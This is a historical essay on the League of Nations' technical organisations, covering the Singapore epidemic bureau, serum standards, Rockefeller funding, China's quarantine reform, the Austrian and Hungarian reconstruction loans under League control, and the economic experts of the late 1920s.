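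The Health Organisation began collecting epidemic statistics in Geneva in 1921. In 1922 Mikinosuke Miyajima, a Japanese member of the Health Committee, warned his colleagues that people in the Far East suspected the League of caring only about Europe. Rajchman sent White on a tour of ports from India to Japan. The Indian Medical Service at first refused to receive him, saying that its reports went through British official channels, but later agreed. White returned with a plan for an eastern bureau, which the League opened in Singapore.

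The bureau started its service in March 1925. Its founding members included independent states such as China, Japan and Siam alongside British, French and Dutch colonies. New Mandala's *The Singapore Bureau* describes the routine. Each week the health administrations filled in a standard report of their cases of cholera, plague, smallpox and other infectious diseases. They sent it to Singapore, usually by cable, which cost Asian ports much less than cabling Geneva. The bureau's staff combined the reports into a bulletin, and a French wireless station in Saigon and a Dutch one on Java broadcast it free of charge, normally on Fridays. Stations in North Borneo, India and Madagascar relayed it. Port doctors used the bulletin to decide which ships to stop, and ships at sea used it to avoid infected ports. Longer reports on subjects such as quarantine rules and rats followed by mail.

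Accounts of the network's size differ, mainly because they cover different years and count different things. The Singapore bureau was in touch with 66 ports in 1926 and with 135 ports in 50 states and territories in 1931. Later in the 1930s it reached 180 ports and broadcast daily through nine stations. Histories of the bureau also give a total of 137 ports, which probably dates from about 1931 because it is so close to that year's count. The much larger 1926 figures of 116 countries and 696 cities are for the League's worldwide reports. They must include colonies, since there were far fewer independent states at the time.

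Two ships that reached Bangkok illustrate how the bulletins could help a port prepare for cholera. In 1925, sailors from a Norwegian steamer, the *Solriken*, started an outbreak that killed several thousand people. When the *Kwai Yang* arrived from Hong Kong and Swatow in 1938, the port doctors knew from the bulletins that cholera was spreading in those ports, and the crew had reported a death on board. The doctors examined all 466 people, sent 14 suspected cases to hospital and kept everyone else on the ship for five days. No outbreak followed. Two cases can't prove that the bulletins made the difference, and the crew's message would have alerted the port anyway, but the bulletins gave the doctors additional warning.

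The bureau could not check what governments told it. The Supervisory Body for drugs could make an estimate for a country that sent none, but the bureau in Singapore had no way to estimate cholera cases in a port that sent no reports. Rajchman's colleague Boudreau, in *Health Work of the League of Nations*, conceded in 1934 that the data were only as good as the national health services behind them, though he thought publication pushed those services to improve. Publication could also penalize good services. Sir George Buchanan of the British health ministry, the Health Committee's most persistent critic, complained that the League's disease maps made Britain appear to have more disease than countries that counted fewer of their cases.

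The League addressed this by training the people who did the counting. By 1934, according to Boudreau, it had taken 587 health officials from 61 countries on study tours of one another's health services and had sent another 175 abroad individually. Many governments now had an official who knew the Geneva staff and what they wanted.

Treaty law moved in the same direction. *Globalizing the 1926 International Sanitary Convention* (2011) describes how the 1926 revision relied less on quarantine and more on epidemic information that regional networks would exchange. The League had already been broadcasting such information from Singapore for more than a year. Japan's conduct is the best evidence that governments valued the service. It kept giving the Singapore bureau money and technical help after leaving the League in 1933 following the dispute over its invasion of Manchuria.

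### Measuring a serum

Diphtheria serum contains antitoxin, which neutralizes the poison made by the diphtheria bacterium. Laboratories produced the serum in living animals, so one batch could be much stronger than another, and a doctor could not judge the dose from the volume. The League of Nations' *Chronicle of the Health Organisation* (1939) explains that the strength of such remedies could be found only by testing them on animals alongside a standard preparation. Laboratories had earlier used "rabbit units" or "mouse units", meaning the dose that had a chosen effect on the animal, but animals vary in how they respond to the same dose.

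An example with invented figures shows why a shared standard helps. The standard serum is defined as containing 10 units per milligram. In one laboratory, a guinea pig needs 1 milligram of the standard to survive a fixed dose of poison, but 2 milligrams of a new batch. The batch is therefore half as strong as the standard and contains 5 units per milligram. A second laboratory's guinea pigs are more sensitive to the poison and need 1.5 milligrams of the standard or 3 of the batch. A unit defined as the amount of serum that protects a guinea pig would differ between the two laboratories, but measuring against the standard gives 5 units per milligram in both.

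Before 1914, the German scientist Paul Ehrlich had worked out a system for measuring antitoxins against a common standard, which his institute in Frankfurt kept. The war made this arrangement impossible, and several competing units for diphtheria and tetanus antitoxins came into use. Thorvald Madsen, the president of the League's Health Committee, ran the Danish state serum institute and had good contacts on both sides of the war. In December 1921, scientists from the former enemy countries met under the League and agreed to work on common standards, with Madsen's institute as caretaker. They reached this agreement even though, as Anstead notes, researchers at the Pasteur Institutes were refusing to collaborate with Germans at the time.

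From then on Copenhagen, and later London, sent free samples to laboratories around the world. By 1935 the League's commission had set 29 standards, including eleven for sera and four for vitamins. It reported in 1937 that 31 countries had officially adopted them, although its breakdown by continent, which Borowy reprints, totals 30. Borowy sees some propaganda in the report but judges that the effect on medicine was profound.

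A government gave up nothing by adopting the standard, and a laboratory that kept its own unit would have found it harder to explain its doses to anyone else. Users did not have to trust the League's opinion, since a competent laboratory with a sample could repeat the test. When the League compared blood tests for syphilis, it invited the inventors of the competing tests to run them on unlabelled samples at the same conference. Boudreau thought scientists accepted the results because the inventors had taken part. Their participation gave the work some input legitimacy in addition to its good result. Standardisation was an easy case, though, because every country wanted to know how strong its serum was. It was the sort of case Paul Reinsch had in mind when he said that international bodies work where interests already agree.

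### Rockefeller money

The League's own budget paid for only part of this. In 1922 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, agreed to support the epidemic reporting service for five years. It gave the service $350,700 between 1923 and 1929. That total probably includes the $155,000 that the Singapore bureau received between 1924 and 1929. According to New Mandala, the grant covered a large part of the bureau's costs, and members' yearly contributions supplemented it. The Foundation's share of the whole health budget was certainly smaller. Boudreau divides the 1935 budget into the League's own money, grants from Rockefeller and the Milbank Memorial Fund (another American charity), and a separate budget for Singapore that drew on the League and Asian governments. His article appeared in the journal of the Milbank Fund, one of his funders.

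The Foundation intended to fund the service only until governments saw its value and began paying for it themselves. Its support nevertheless lasted until 1937, which suggests that governments liked the reports but were reluctant to pay for them.

There is good evidence that the Foundation's money bought influence. The first head of the reporting service, Edgar Sydenstricker, was an American government statistician recommended by Wickliffe Rose, the director of the Foundation's health board. Rose worried about how this would look, and Rajchman explained that he had also mentioned the US Public Health Service's support so that the choice would not seem to rest on Rose's word. Most of the service's early statisticians were Americans or had studied in the United States. The Foundation also chose what to pay for. In 1920 it refused to help fight typhus in Poland, citing the war there and America's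 absence from the League. Two years later it agreed to fund statistics, an uncontroversial subject. According to Weinding's *La Fundación Rockefeller y el Organismo de Salud* (2000), few countries went without Rockefeller grants after the First World War, so some of the experts who might have objected probably had grants to protect.

However, Rose refused to send a representative to the Health Committee, and the organization could defy the Foundation on a question that mattered to the Foundation's staff. In 1924 the League's Malaria Commission toured infected regions. One of its founders, the British doctor S. P. James, came back calling for better food and housing and large-scale use of quinine. This enraged Lewis Hackett, a senior Rockefeller official who wanted to concentrate on killing mosquitoes. The commission's 1927 report was meant as a compromise but was much closer to James's position.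 It concluded that most places could afford only to reduce malaria. Borowy warns against treating this as a simple clash between two institutions, because scientists within the commission disagreed too. Boudreau's claim that the members' differences "disappeared" once they had travelled together is hard to believe.

Private money also protected the organization from governments. Buchanan had proposed that the British, American and Italian health ministries lend their expertise to the new reporting service. Rajchman and most of the committee rejected this, and Rose confirmed that the grant was for an independent centre. On this evidence, the Foundation had a good deal of influence over which work the organization could afford and whom it hired, but much less over what its experts concluded. This is a milder form of capture than a funder dictating results, but harder to detect, because work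 that was never funded leaves no reports to examine.

### From epidemics to social medicine

In the 1930s the organization turned to social medicine, which looks for the causes of illness in how people live. It studied rural health services, housing, nutrition and the effects of unemployment. Borowy, in *International Social Medicine between the Wars*, shows that the topics came from governments, so the staff did not simply give themselves this larger mandate. India, Poland and Spain, for example, asked for work on rural hygiene in 1928, and 25 European states attended a conference on it in 1931. But she finds that the studies then developed independently of these requests and reached conclusions that many governments may not have wanted.

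In 1933 Wallace Aykroyd, one of the League's health staff, compared the cost of an adequate diet with unemployment benefits. In England a couple with three children would have needed 63 per cent of their benefit to buy this diet, and in Germany a couple with one child would have needed 83 per cent. Aykroyd wrote carefully, but his comparison clearly implied that some families were malnourished because their governments paid them too little.

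The same year, a group of League experts wrote a report on protecting health services during the Depression. The health staff then took the very unusual step of appealing directly to public opinion, calling for compulsory sickness insurance and a single central health organization to replace many separate services. Buchanan objected that the League was using the economic crisis as "a pretext for international action" on how states ran their public services. The British health minister likewise saw no useful purpose in an international housing standard. Both objections concerned sovereignty, and they were stronger than any that could have been raised against a standard unit of diphtheria serum.

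The new subjects also could not be settled by the old method of comparison with a standard sample. The housing experts looked for physical measures of a healthy home but found it nearly impossible to separate health from a feeling of comfort. An early study of the Depression estimated that unemployment affected 50 to 60 million people but found no clear harm in the death and sickness statistics, though researchers in Vienna later measured stunted growth. If a government disliked the advice on sickness insurance, neither it nor the League could settle the matter with a sample from Copenhagen.

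How much support the organization lost by widening its mandate is less certain. Buchanan was alone in the Health Committee in attacking the appeal. The Assembly had cut the health budget during the Depression, but it cut the League's other budgets too, and in 1934 its finance committee passed the health estimates without comment. The wider mandate clearly annoyed Britain, one of the League's most important members, and probably left the organization with fewer defenders when a more serious quarrel arose over China.

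### China takes back its ports

Foreign governments had forced China to open "treaty ports" in the nineteenth century and still had great power there in the 1920s. British officers ran the Chinese customs service, which was responsible for quarantine. British and American doctors in private practice inspected ships part-time. No single country could offer to reform this system without offending the others. When an American doctor in Beijing asked the Rockefeller Foundation to take on the reform, the Foundation refused because quarantine involved questions of sovereignty, and suggested the League instead.

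China's new Nationalist government had the same idea for its own reasons. In 1929 a Chinese health journal printed a protest against American medical officers who were examining passengers in Shanghai. The protest called for a modern Chinese quarantine service so that foreigners would have no excuse to step in. The government invited Rajchman, who toured the country that winter and helped draw up a three-year health plan. The League sent an Australian quarantine expert to inspect the ports and paid for a Chinese doctor to study harbours from Hamburg to New Orleans.

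China invited the League's Health Organisation into its health administration in order to get foreign governments out. The National Quarantine Service opened in 1930 under Wu Liande, a doctor who had fought plague in Manchuria. It applied the international rules, counted cases in the international categories and cabled its figures to the Singapore bureau. This made it harder for foreign governments to argue that China could not protect their ships, and by 1932 most of them had handed over quarantine in the ports. When shipping companies complained, Wu replied that his service "merely complies with international regulations". China was also pressing for other powers at the time, including control of its tariffs, so the League does not deserve all the credit.

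Macfadyen calls the China programme the first that an international health organization and a state devised together. China's health minister, Liu Ruiheng, also became vice-chairman of the Health Committee in Geneva.

### Rajchman and Japan

Rajchman's work in China expanded beyond ports and hospitals. He became a close friend of T. V. Soong, the finance minister, who wanted League experts to help plan the whole economy. Jordan reports in *China's National Economic Council and the League of Nations Experts, 1929–1937* that Soong lobbied British and French representatives to have Rajchman appointed the League's agent in China, despite Japanese complaints that Rajchman was not objective. Jordan also writes that when Japan seized Manchuria in September 1931, Rajchman urged Soong and the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to take the matter to the League rather than negotiate directly with Tokyo.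 According to Chiang's diary, Rajchman promised that the Japanese would retreat. Jordan draws on a biography that used Rajchman's letters, and he admires the mission, so he had no motive to exaggerate Rajchman's partisanship.

In 1933 the League made Rajchman its technical agent in China, after Soong had offered to pay the agent's salary and expenses. Officials assured Japan that the work was strictly "non-political". This was hard to maintain, because Rajchman advised one side in a war and that side had offered to fund his post. In April 1934 the Japanese foreign ministry warned Western countries not to give China financial or technical help that hindered Japan. Its diplomats also lobbied against Rajchman's reappointment, threatening to cut imports from Japan's trading partners. He returned to his health post in Geneva that year.

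A more discreet director might have avoided some of this, but probably not all of it. Japan wanted China weak and dependent, so even neutral advice on roads, silk and hospitals would have worked against Japanese policy. Japan objected to international help in building a rival state, but it was still helping to pay for the Singapore bureau, which warned its ports about cholera.

Rajchman's post had little protection. His staff formed part of the League's general Secretariat, so he depended on the Secretary-General, who from 1933 was Joseph Avenol of France. By 1938 Avenol supported appeasement of Germany and Italy. *League Sensation*, a press report from that October, said that the dictatorships had demanded a purge of the Secretariat as a condition for returning to the League, and that the purge had begun. One anti-fascist official had a permanent contract, so Avenol abolished his post, officially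 to save money.

Secretary-General Avenol removed Rajchman a few months later. LONSEA's *LoN Health Section*, a database entry on the League's staff, lists Raymond Gautier, a former director of the Singapore bureau, as head of the section from 1 February 1939. The League was short of money, and UN Geneva dates a wider merger of departments to the same year, so saving money may have been more than an excuse. But Rajchman was an obvious person to sacrifice after China, because Avenol wanted better relations with the dictatorships.

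The Singapore bureau closed when Japan captured the city in 1942. During the war Rajchman proposed a United Nations health service, which others thought too radical, and he had no part in preparing the World Health Organization. He later helped found UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. Macfadyen traces the WHO's constitution to papers that the League's remaining health staff drafted between 1943 and 1945. Those papers were also the source of the WHO's definition of health, which includes "social well-being".

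## The League's loans to Austria and Hungary

The League's financial experts had more power than its health experts, who could show that unemployment benefits were too low to buy a healthy diet but could not make a government raise them. In Austria between 1922 and 1926, a League official could withhold the money the government had borrowed until it cut its budget. No other League body intervened so deeply in a member state. Austria had signed a treaty that allowed this, but people still argue about how freely it consented.

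### How Austria ran out of money

The peace settlement of 1919 left Austria with about 6.5 million people, a third of them in Vienna, and cut the capital off from much of the land that had fed it. The new republic also took on tens of thousands of the old empire's officials. Parliament approved spending of 70.6 billion crowns for the year to June 1921, but the finance ministry expected to collect less than 30 billion (Deak 2010, *Dismantling Empire*).

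Foreign credits covered part of the deficit, and the government increasingly printed money to cover the rest. The new notes pushed up prices, which widened the deficit further because taxes were worth less by the time people paid them and the state's bills for wages and food subsidies rose. By the end of 1921 Austria had hyperinflation. In the first eight months of 1922 the notes in circulation grew from 174 billion crowns to more than a trillion, an average of about 24 per cent a month.

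Austria could offer lenders almost nothing as security, because other governments already held claims on its assets for reparations, earlier loans and occupation costs. In April 1922 it failed to persuade all the Allies to lift these claims. Ignaz Seipel became chancellor in May and first tried to raise taxes, cut spending and stop printing money. His plan collapsed in August, when foreign-controlled banks refused to support a new central bank without Allied guarantees. He then asked London for £15 million. The Allied governments passed the request to the League, saying they did not want new loans to "be thrown away like those made in the past".

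Seipel's remaining leverage was Austria's weakness. He toured Czechoslovakia, Germany and Italy, spreading word that Austria might break up or come under the control of one of its neighbours. On 6 September he warned the League in Geneva that Austria's collapse would tear a hole in the middle of Europe, and four weeks later he had an agreement.

### The Geneva Protocols

The agreement consisted of three protocols signed on 4 October 1922. Protocol I was political, and the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Customs Regime Between Germany and Austria* (1931) reprints it in full. Britain, Czechoslovakia, France and Italy promised to respect Austria's independence, territory and sovereignty. Austria promised not to give up its independence, or to grant any state exclusive advantages that threatened it. This ended many Austrians' hopes of joining Germany. When the two countries planned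 a customs union in 1931, the Court advised by eight votes to seven that the union would break the protocol.

Protocol II, reproduced in the League of Nations' *Restoration of Austria* (1922), let Austria issue bonds to raise up to 650 million gold crowns, a unit based on the currency's pre-war value. Of this, 520 million would cover the expected deficits and 130 million would repay advances that governments had made earlier that year.

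Foreign governments guaranteed the yearly payments on most of the loan. The four main guarantors each guaranteed 20 per cent of the 520 million, or 416 million in total. Britain, Czechoslovakia and France guaranteed the 130 million for old advances, with Italy taking over a part in some circumstances. These guarantees covered 546 million, or 84 per cent of the loan. Spain offered to guarantee up to 5 per cent more.

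The guarantors sat on a Committee of Control. The four main guarantors had twenty votes each, and any others had one vote for each per cent of the loan they guaranteed. The committee approved the terms of the loan and could demand accounts. If the revenues Austria had pledged to bondholders fell short, it could require Austria to pledge others. But it could communicate only with the League's representative in Vienna, the Commissioner-General.

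Protocol III required the Austrian government to draw up a reform programme within a month and balance its budget permanently within two years. The government gave up the right to issue paper money, which passed to a central bank with "complete autonomy" from the government. It also had to ask parliament for a law letting it take any measure within the programme for two years without further approval. The law would apply to "any Government which may then be in power", so if the opposition won an election, it would inherit the programme and the power to carry it out.

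### How the control worked

The Council chose Alfred Zimmerman, the mayor of Rotterdam, as Commissioner-General. His credentials included suppressing a socialist uprising in 1918 (Martin, 2015). He took up the post in December 1922, and only the Council could dismiss him. Austria paid for his office, but the Council approved the expenses, so the government could not cut off his funding.

His power over the budget came from controlling the money at several points:

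1. The proceeds of the loan were out of the government's reach until Zimmerman authorized it to spend them.
2. All the receipts from customs and the state tobacco monopoly went into a special account as officials collected them. Zimmerman alone controlled this account, which existed to make sure that bondholders got their money.
3. He compared the government's progress with the programme and reported to the Council every month.
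4. If the reforms fell behind, he could withhold loan money. If he thought the government was managing the customs or the tobacco monopoly badly enough to endanger the bondholders' security, he could have another administration take over.
5. The government could not escape by printing money or borrowing elsewhere. The new central bank controlled the notes, the League placed an adviser in the bank, and any other loan needed Zimmerman's consent.

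Suppose, with invented figures, that the government must spend 70 million crowns in a month and collects 50 million, including 15 million from customs and tobacco. Zimmerman keeps 5 million of that 15 million for the bondholders and releases the rest. The government then has 45 million and can get the remaining 25 million only from the loan. If the government has dismissed fewer officials than it promised, Zimmerman can withhold the 25 million until it catches up.

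Under the treaty, his conditions could serve only the reform programme and the security of the loan, and Austria could appeal to the Council if it thought he had abused his authority. But Britain, France and Italy had permanent seats on the Council and had also guaranteed the loan, so Austria would be appealing partly to governments whose own money was at risk.

The limits were also loose, because almost anything can affect a budget. In one report, Zimmerman called for a change in "the whole atmosphere" of Austrian life and a return to saving. TIME magazine summarized him as warning that financial control could never end if the "reckless strikes and fevered frivolities" continued.

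Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, used the Austrian loan to promote independent central banks across Europe (Truong-Loï, Woker and colleagues, *Book Forum*, 2024). Zimmerman seems to have followed Norman's wishes closely when he tightened his control over credit and the budget.

### The currency, the budget and the jobs

The currency recovered first. The crown stopped falling at the end of August 1922, before the protocols existed, and was still stable when investors bought the main loan in 1923. In 1925 Austria replaced it with the schilling, worth 10,000 crowns. People apparently stopped selling crowns once they expected the League to step in and the printing of money to end. In June 1922 Seipel had promised to stop the printing, with many of the same measures, but few people had believed him. This is good evidence for the League's main argument, that outside control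 made a promise credible when a weak government could not.

The loan was expensive. Austria-Forum's *Völkerbundanleihe* records that it raised 611 million gold crowns after costs, in ten currencies, at an effective interest rate between 8.6 and 10.2 per cent. Austria had to deposit about half of the money with foreign banks, which paid 3 to 4 per cent. On roughly 305 million crowns, the difference would have cost Austria at least 14 million a year while the deposits lasted. Yet by 1924 Arthur Salter could report for the League that Austria would not need the whole loan to cover its deficits.

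Much of the saving was supposed to come from dismissing 100,000 public employees, about a third of the total. By December 1925 the government had cut 96,613 jobs, including 39,783 in the federal railways and 22,946 in the central administration. The ministry of social affairs lost more than half its officials. The government automatically dismissed employees who had reached 54 without completing thirty years' service. The Karl Polanyi Society points out that the dismissals increased spending at first, because the state owed severance pay and pensions.

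Unemployment rose in the middle of the decade, partly because the programme put tens of thousands of people out of work and kept credit tight, and partly because neighbouring states were shutting out Austrian exports. Warnock (2016), in *The first bailout*, judges that the programme's orthodox measures had a mixed and in many ways negative effect on the economy, and that the programme worsened relations between the national government and the city government of Vienna. Deak thinks it also did political damage, because officials who lost their security stopped identifying with the republic. The programme may have contributed to the collapse of Austrian democracy in the 1930s, but the Depression and a civil war came in between, so it is hard to say how much.

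Control lasted until June 1926, about three and a half years, although the protocol had allowed two years for balancing the budget. The Council decided when Austria was stable enough for control to end, so the government could not dismiss Zimmerman once it no longer needed the money. A banking crisis in 1931 led to another League loan and a second period of supervision. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Assistance to Austria* (1936) reports that the League voted in September 1936 to withdraw its representative and its adviser at the central bank.

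### Had Austria consented?

Seipel had more trouble getting Protocol III through parliament than the other two protocols. Austria had one of Europe's strongest social democratic parties and well-organized public unions, whose members would lose their jobs. Opponents complained that a foreigner could override a budget that elected representatives had passed. Some said the League had exploited Austria's weakness to "institute a foreign tyranny", a charge Salter recorded in his survey of the scheme. Newspapers on both the left and the right attacked "western financial colonialism".

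The League replied that Austria, a member of the League, had agreed to everything. This was formally true. The UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III concerning Obligations Accepted by Austria* (1922) lists an Austrian signature on 4 October and a ratification on 2 December. The League also replied that Zimmerman worked for an international body, so Austria had not submitted to any one foreign power or to its creditors.

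People can consent in desperate circumstances and still mean it, as patients do before emergency surgery. Nobody threatened to invade Austria if it refused the loan, and it could have carried on without one, though probably with hunger and disorder. If agreements made under pressure were never valid, no country in trouble could make a binding agreement with anyone who might help it.

But the states offering to help had also removed some of Austria's alternatives. The Allies had drawn its borders, forbidden it to join Germany without the Council's permission, and held claims on the assets it might have pledged to another lender. Three of the four main guarantors, Britain, France and Italy, were leading Allied powers. The reply that Austria consented is therefore weaker than it would be for a country whose crisis was entirely its own doing.

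The historian Jamie Martin, replying to his critics in the forum organized by Truong-Loï and colleagues, argues that a conservative Austrian government accepted League control partly to get around Social Democratic opposition to the cuts. Deak's account supports him. Seipel used the reconstruction to settle an old constitutional dispute, and in 1925 the provinces gained control of federal offices that had answered to Vienna. He was therefore more the League's partner than its victim, and he could blame it for policies he wanted anyway. This makes both the government's consent and the opposition's complaint more convincing, because foreign control had strengthened one side of a domestic argument.

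The claim that the control was international has more support than the League's harshest critics admit. Marcus (2020), in *Austria, the League of Nations, and the Birth of Multilateral Financial Control*, stresses that neither bondholders nor the guarantor governments had direct oversight of Austria, and that negotiating in Geneva kept Austria's neighbours from using the reconstruction for their own ends. The protocols largely support this. Italy could not give Zimmerman orders, and it needed other members' votes to get a decision from the Committee of Control. But the guarantors still had considerable influence, because they could approve loan terms and demand more security.

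An international body can also be close to creditors without taking instructions from them. The League's Financial Committee designed the scheme, and its members included private bankers such as Marcus Wallenberg of Stockholm and C. E. ter Meulen of Amsterdam. Decorzant (2007), in *Private and public initiatives in the Economic and Financial Organization*, describes the League's economic and financial committees as quite independent and free to choose their own subjects, although governments picked the members. Warnock finds that financiers were central to the Austrian programme and that it reflected their beliefs about sound finance. The scheme was well insulated from Austrian politics but much less so from the banking profession. Many of the experts already thought as creditors did, so nobody had to instruct them, as with the old China hands on the Opium Board.

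### An imperial model in the middle of Europe

Martin's book *The Meddlers* (2022) argues more broadly that the League took methods empires had used on weaker countries and made them acceptable as international cooperation. One of his main examples is Egypt, which was close to bankruptcy in 1876 when it accepted a commission of Europeans who oversaw its budget and controlled some of its revenues. The debt office that resulted lasted until 1940. Creditors' governments imposed similar arrangements on the Ottoman Empire, Tunisia and other states that were only nominally independent or not independent at all.

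According to Martin's earlier essay, bankers considering the Austrian loan wanted essentially the system that foreigners ran in Ottoman Turkey or in the Chinese customs service. League officials objected that this would cause severe political distress in "civilized" Europe, but then studied those systems as blueprints. Gautier Morin (2024), in *Democracy, Authoritarianism and Global Economic Governance*, quotes Martin's evidence that the governments involved agreed not to treat Austria like "an Asiatic or African Community". Those who objected accepted that such control was humiliating, but opposed it only for Europeans.

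League officials did change the model of foreign financial control used in China and the Ottoman Empire. Creditors had no representatives in charge in Vienna, and the League acted as an intermediary between them and the Austrian state. A bondholder who feared a loss could complain to Geneva, where he might once have asked his government to send a warship. Austria was also free of its controller in less than four years, although outside control returned in another form after 1931. But Martin cites the historian Anne Orde's view that the League had more control over Austria's public finances than foreign administrators had over those of China or the Ottoman Empire. The League's control was therefore shorter and less violent than the earlier kind, but at least as intrusive while it lasted.

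The Austrian scheme's imperial origins are therefore well established, but it is less certain that the League made this kind of debt control respectable. In *Webinar Summary*, Forster reports a talk in which Martin presented the League's work in Austria as a softer form of imperial debt control, and Forster calls the League a "legitimation machine". But Martin also finds that by the end of the 1920s League control carried such a stigma that few governments would accept it, so the League did not do much to legitimize the practice among borrowers.

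It may have worked better on lenders and officials. The League's conditional loans later became a model for the International Monetary Fund's, which governments founded in 1944 to help countries that run short of foreign currency. Mazur (2023), in *The birth of global economic meddling*, complains that Martin tells the story mainly from the records of Wall Street, the City of London, the League and the great powers, with little from the countries that received the loans. This matters for the claim about respectability, because bankers' files are better evidence of what bankers found acceptable than of what Austrian railway workers thought.

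### Hungary accepts and Portugal refuses

In 1924 Hungary took a League loan of 250 million gold crowns, which was smaller than Austria's and had no guarantee from foreign governments. Investors relied on the revenues Hungary had pledged and on the League's supervision, which suggests that Zimmerman's work in Austria had given them some confidence in League control. The Commissioner-General was Jeremiah Smith, a Boston lawyer, so an American again held an important League post while the United States stayed outside the League. Hungary balanced its budget sooner than the plan required, and Smith left in June 1926, after about two years. The plan's designers had learned from Austria, but Hungary had little more choice than Austria about accepting it, since Hungary too had lost the war, suffered high inflation and owed reparations.

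Countries with other options behaved differently. Some Yugoslav leaders saw the advantages of a League loan, but nationalist opposition made it politically impossible. Serbia, by then part of Yugoslavia, had gone to war in 1914 after refusing to let Austria-Hungary interfere in its affairs.

Portugal is the clearest case, because it approached the League for a loan and then refused the terms in 1928. Its military government had considered a loan in 1927, but the idea of League supervision met fierce opposition, and the finance minister who had proposed it lost his post. António de Oliveira Salazar, an economics professor who became finance minister in April 1928, cut spending and raised taxes without a foreign controller.

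This is fairly strong evidence that Austria and Hungary agreed because they had to. The comparison with Portugal is imperfect because Portugal had been on the winning side in the war and faced nothing like Austria's hyperinflation. By 1928 governments had also seen what League control involved, which Austria could only guess at in 1922.

Portugal's refusal did not give its people more say over their budget. Salazar could impose the cuts because the army had already overthrown the parliamentary republic, and by 1932 he was running the dictatorship himself. Mazur quotes Martin's conclusion that a national dictatorship could enforce austerity "without the need for external controls". In Austria, parliament at least voted on the protocols, and the Social Democrats could keep attacking Zimmerman in the press and at elections.

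## Financial experts in the Depression

The League's financial experts told Austria and other borrowers to tie their currencies to gold. After 1929 the gold standard helped spread and deepen a worldwide depression, yet in 1932 most of the monetary experts the League had chosen still recommended returning to it. They had learned the same doctrine, and several had spent the 1920s putting it into practice. Insulating experts from outside pressure offers little protection against this kind of capture, because the pressure comes from their own profession. Rules that keep outsiders away can make it worse.

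### Independent experts, chosen by governments

The League's Economic and Financial Organisation grew out of a financial conference in Brussels in 1920. It had a Financial Committee, an Economic Committee that dealt mainly with trade, and a staff in the Secretariat under Arthur Salter. Britain had opposed giving the League a larger economic role, partly because London's financiers feared that other countries would use it to criticize British policy. The two committees became permanent only in 1923.

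The committees' members were officially independent experts, but Clavin and Wessels (2005), in *Transnationalism and the League of Nations*, conclude that in reality "there was nothing independent about them". Governments suggested the names, usually of civil servants or people close to a central bank, and the League accepted them. Calling them independent mainly helped governments, which could ignore an expert's unwelcome advice more easily than they could disown a delegate. Decorzant considers the committees quite independent, but Salter's description supports Clavin and Wessels's much harsher view. He wrote that the Economic Committee's members were always "persons ascertained to be acceptable to the Governments".

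The committee also needed consensus. *Seeking governance for world markets* (D'Alessandro, 2007) describes how the committee had three draft treaties on the fair treatment of foreign trade in 1922, but the project stalled after the French member, Daniel Serruys, announced that he would support none of them. The committee then turned to safer legal matters, such as simpler customs forms.

### Going round the governments

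In 1925 Salter proposed a way out of this "closed circle". If governments would not act, the League could gather the people who influenced them at home and let those people agree on a policy first. The League set up a committee of 35 people from 21 countries to prepare a World Economic Conference. It included industrialists, trade unionists, economists and a representative of the cooperative movement, whose members owned shops and other businesses jointly.

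Emmy Freundlich, an Austrian Social Democrat, led an international guild of women cooperators. She argued that housewives managed most household spending but had no say in economic policy because they belonged to no trade union. Boscarello (2026), in *Mobilising Transnational Expertise*, reports that she wanted import duties on essentials such as milk and flour to fall automatically when their prices rose sharply. When the conference met in Geneva in May 1927, Austria's government was the only one that had appointed a woman. The League added three more women from international women's organizations as independent experts, at Salter's suggestion.

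The conference's 194 members and 157 experts, who came from fifty countries, agreed that tariffs should come down. To keep pressure on governments, the League created an Economic Consultative Committee of 64 people, again mostly from outside government. Its members were to monitor what governments did, suggest new ideas and lobby at home for the conference's recommendations. In the terms used for other League bodies, this was an attempt to add input legitimacy without giving governments more control.

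The new committee soon deadlocked over cartels, which are agreements between producers to fix prices or share out markets. Louis Loucheur, a French industrialist and politician, wanted cartels to organize European industry sector by sector, which he thought would then make tariffs easier to cut. Many Nordic industrialists thought free markets would do more for growth. Trade unionists could accept cartels if workers and consumers helped to supervise them, and Freundlich wanted the supervisors to have the power to investigate. Clemens Lammers, a German industrialist, doubted that workers should sit on cartel boards and wanted complaints to go to voluntary arbitration. Because the committee needed unanimity, it recommended little more than collecting information and comparing national laws.

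The League's committee met only in 1928 and 1929. The League postponed the third session several times and then suspended the committee, officially to save money. Its chairman, the former Belgian prime minister Georges Theunis, remarked bitterly in 1931 that such a meeting, with its "absolute lack of powers, could not have achieved anything". Freundlich pointed out that consumers had lost their only direct representation in the League.

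Boscarello mainly blames the Depression, which made governments more protectionist and a consultative committee look useless. D'Alessandro puts more weight on the members' own disagreements, and the dates support this explanation. By the second session, in May 1929, five months before the Wall Street crash, European tariffs were rising again and the members were already disillusioned. The Depression probably ended a committee that had already failed. Salter had assumed that business, labour and consumers would agree more easily without governments present, but their interests conflicted and the committee had no way to settle the conflicts.

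### How the gold standard spread the slump

A country on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, and its laws usually limited how many banknotes the central bank could issue for each unit of gold it held. If the country bought more abroad than it sold, it had to borrow the difference or pay it in gold. For example, if a central bank had already issued the maximum of three times its gold in notes and then lost 10 million crowns of gold, it had to withdraw 30 million crowns of notes. With less money in circulation, prices and wages tended to fall until the country's exports were cheap enough to bring gold back.

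Countries that gained gold were supposed to let their prices rise, which would have shared the burden of adjustment, but nothing forced them to. In the late 1920s gold flowed into France and the United States, which largely stored it, so other countries had to push their prices down further. Falling prices made debts harder to repay. If the price of grain halved, a farmer who owed 1,000 crowns had to sell twice as much grain to clear the debt. Economic historians now commonly see the gold standard as the main link between the slumps in different countries.

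### The Gold Delegation

In the summer of 1929, before the slump, the League's Financial Committee appointed a group of monetary experts, known as the Gold Delegation, to study why the purchasing power of gold changed and how this affected "the economic life of the nations". This was a question about prices, because when gold buys more, prices in gold-standard countries are falling.

The leading central bankers did not want the inquiry. In 1928 Salter asked Benjamin Strong, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to support it, and Strong refused. According to Clavin's *Habit Not Heredity*, Strong's successor, George Harrison, said he would tolerate the inquiry only if "the most responsible people" served on it, it worked slowly and without publicity, and it issued no substantive reports. He still declined to send anyone. Salter did not accept all these terms, but he promised the central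 banks he would make the study "as unobjectionable as possible" to them. Montagu Norman of the Bank of England told his foreign colleagues that he disapproved of the inquiry while privately encouraging the League's staff to pursue it.

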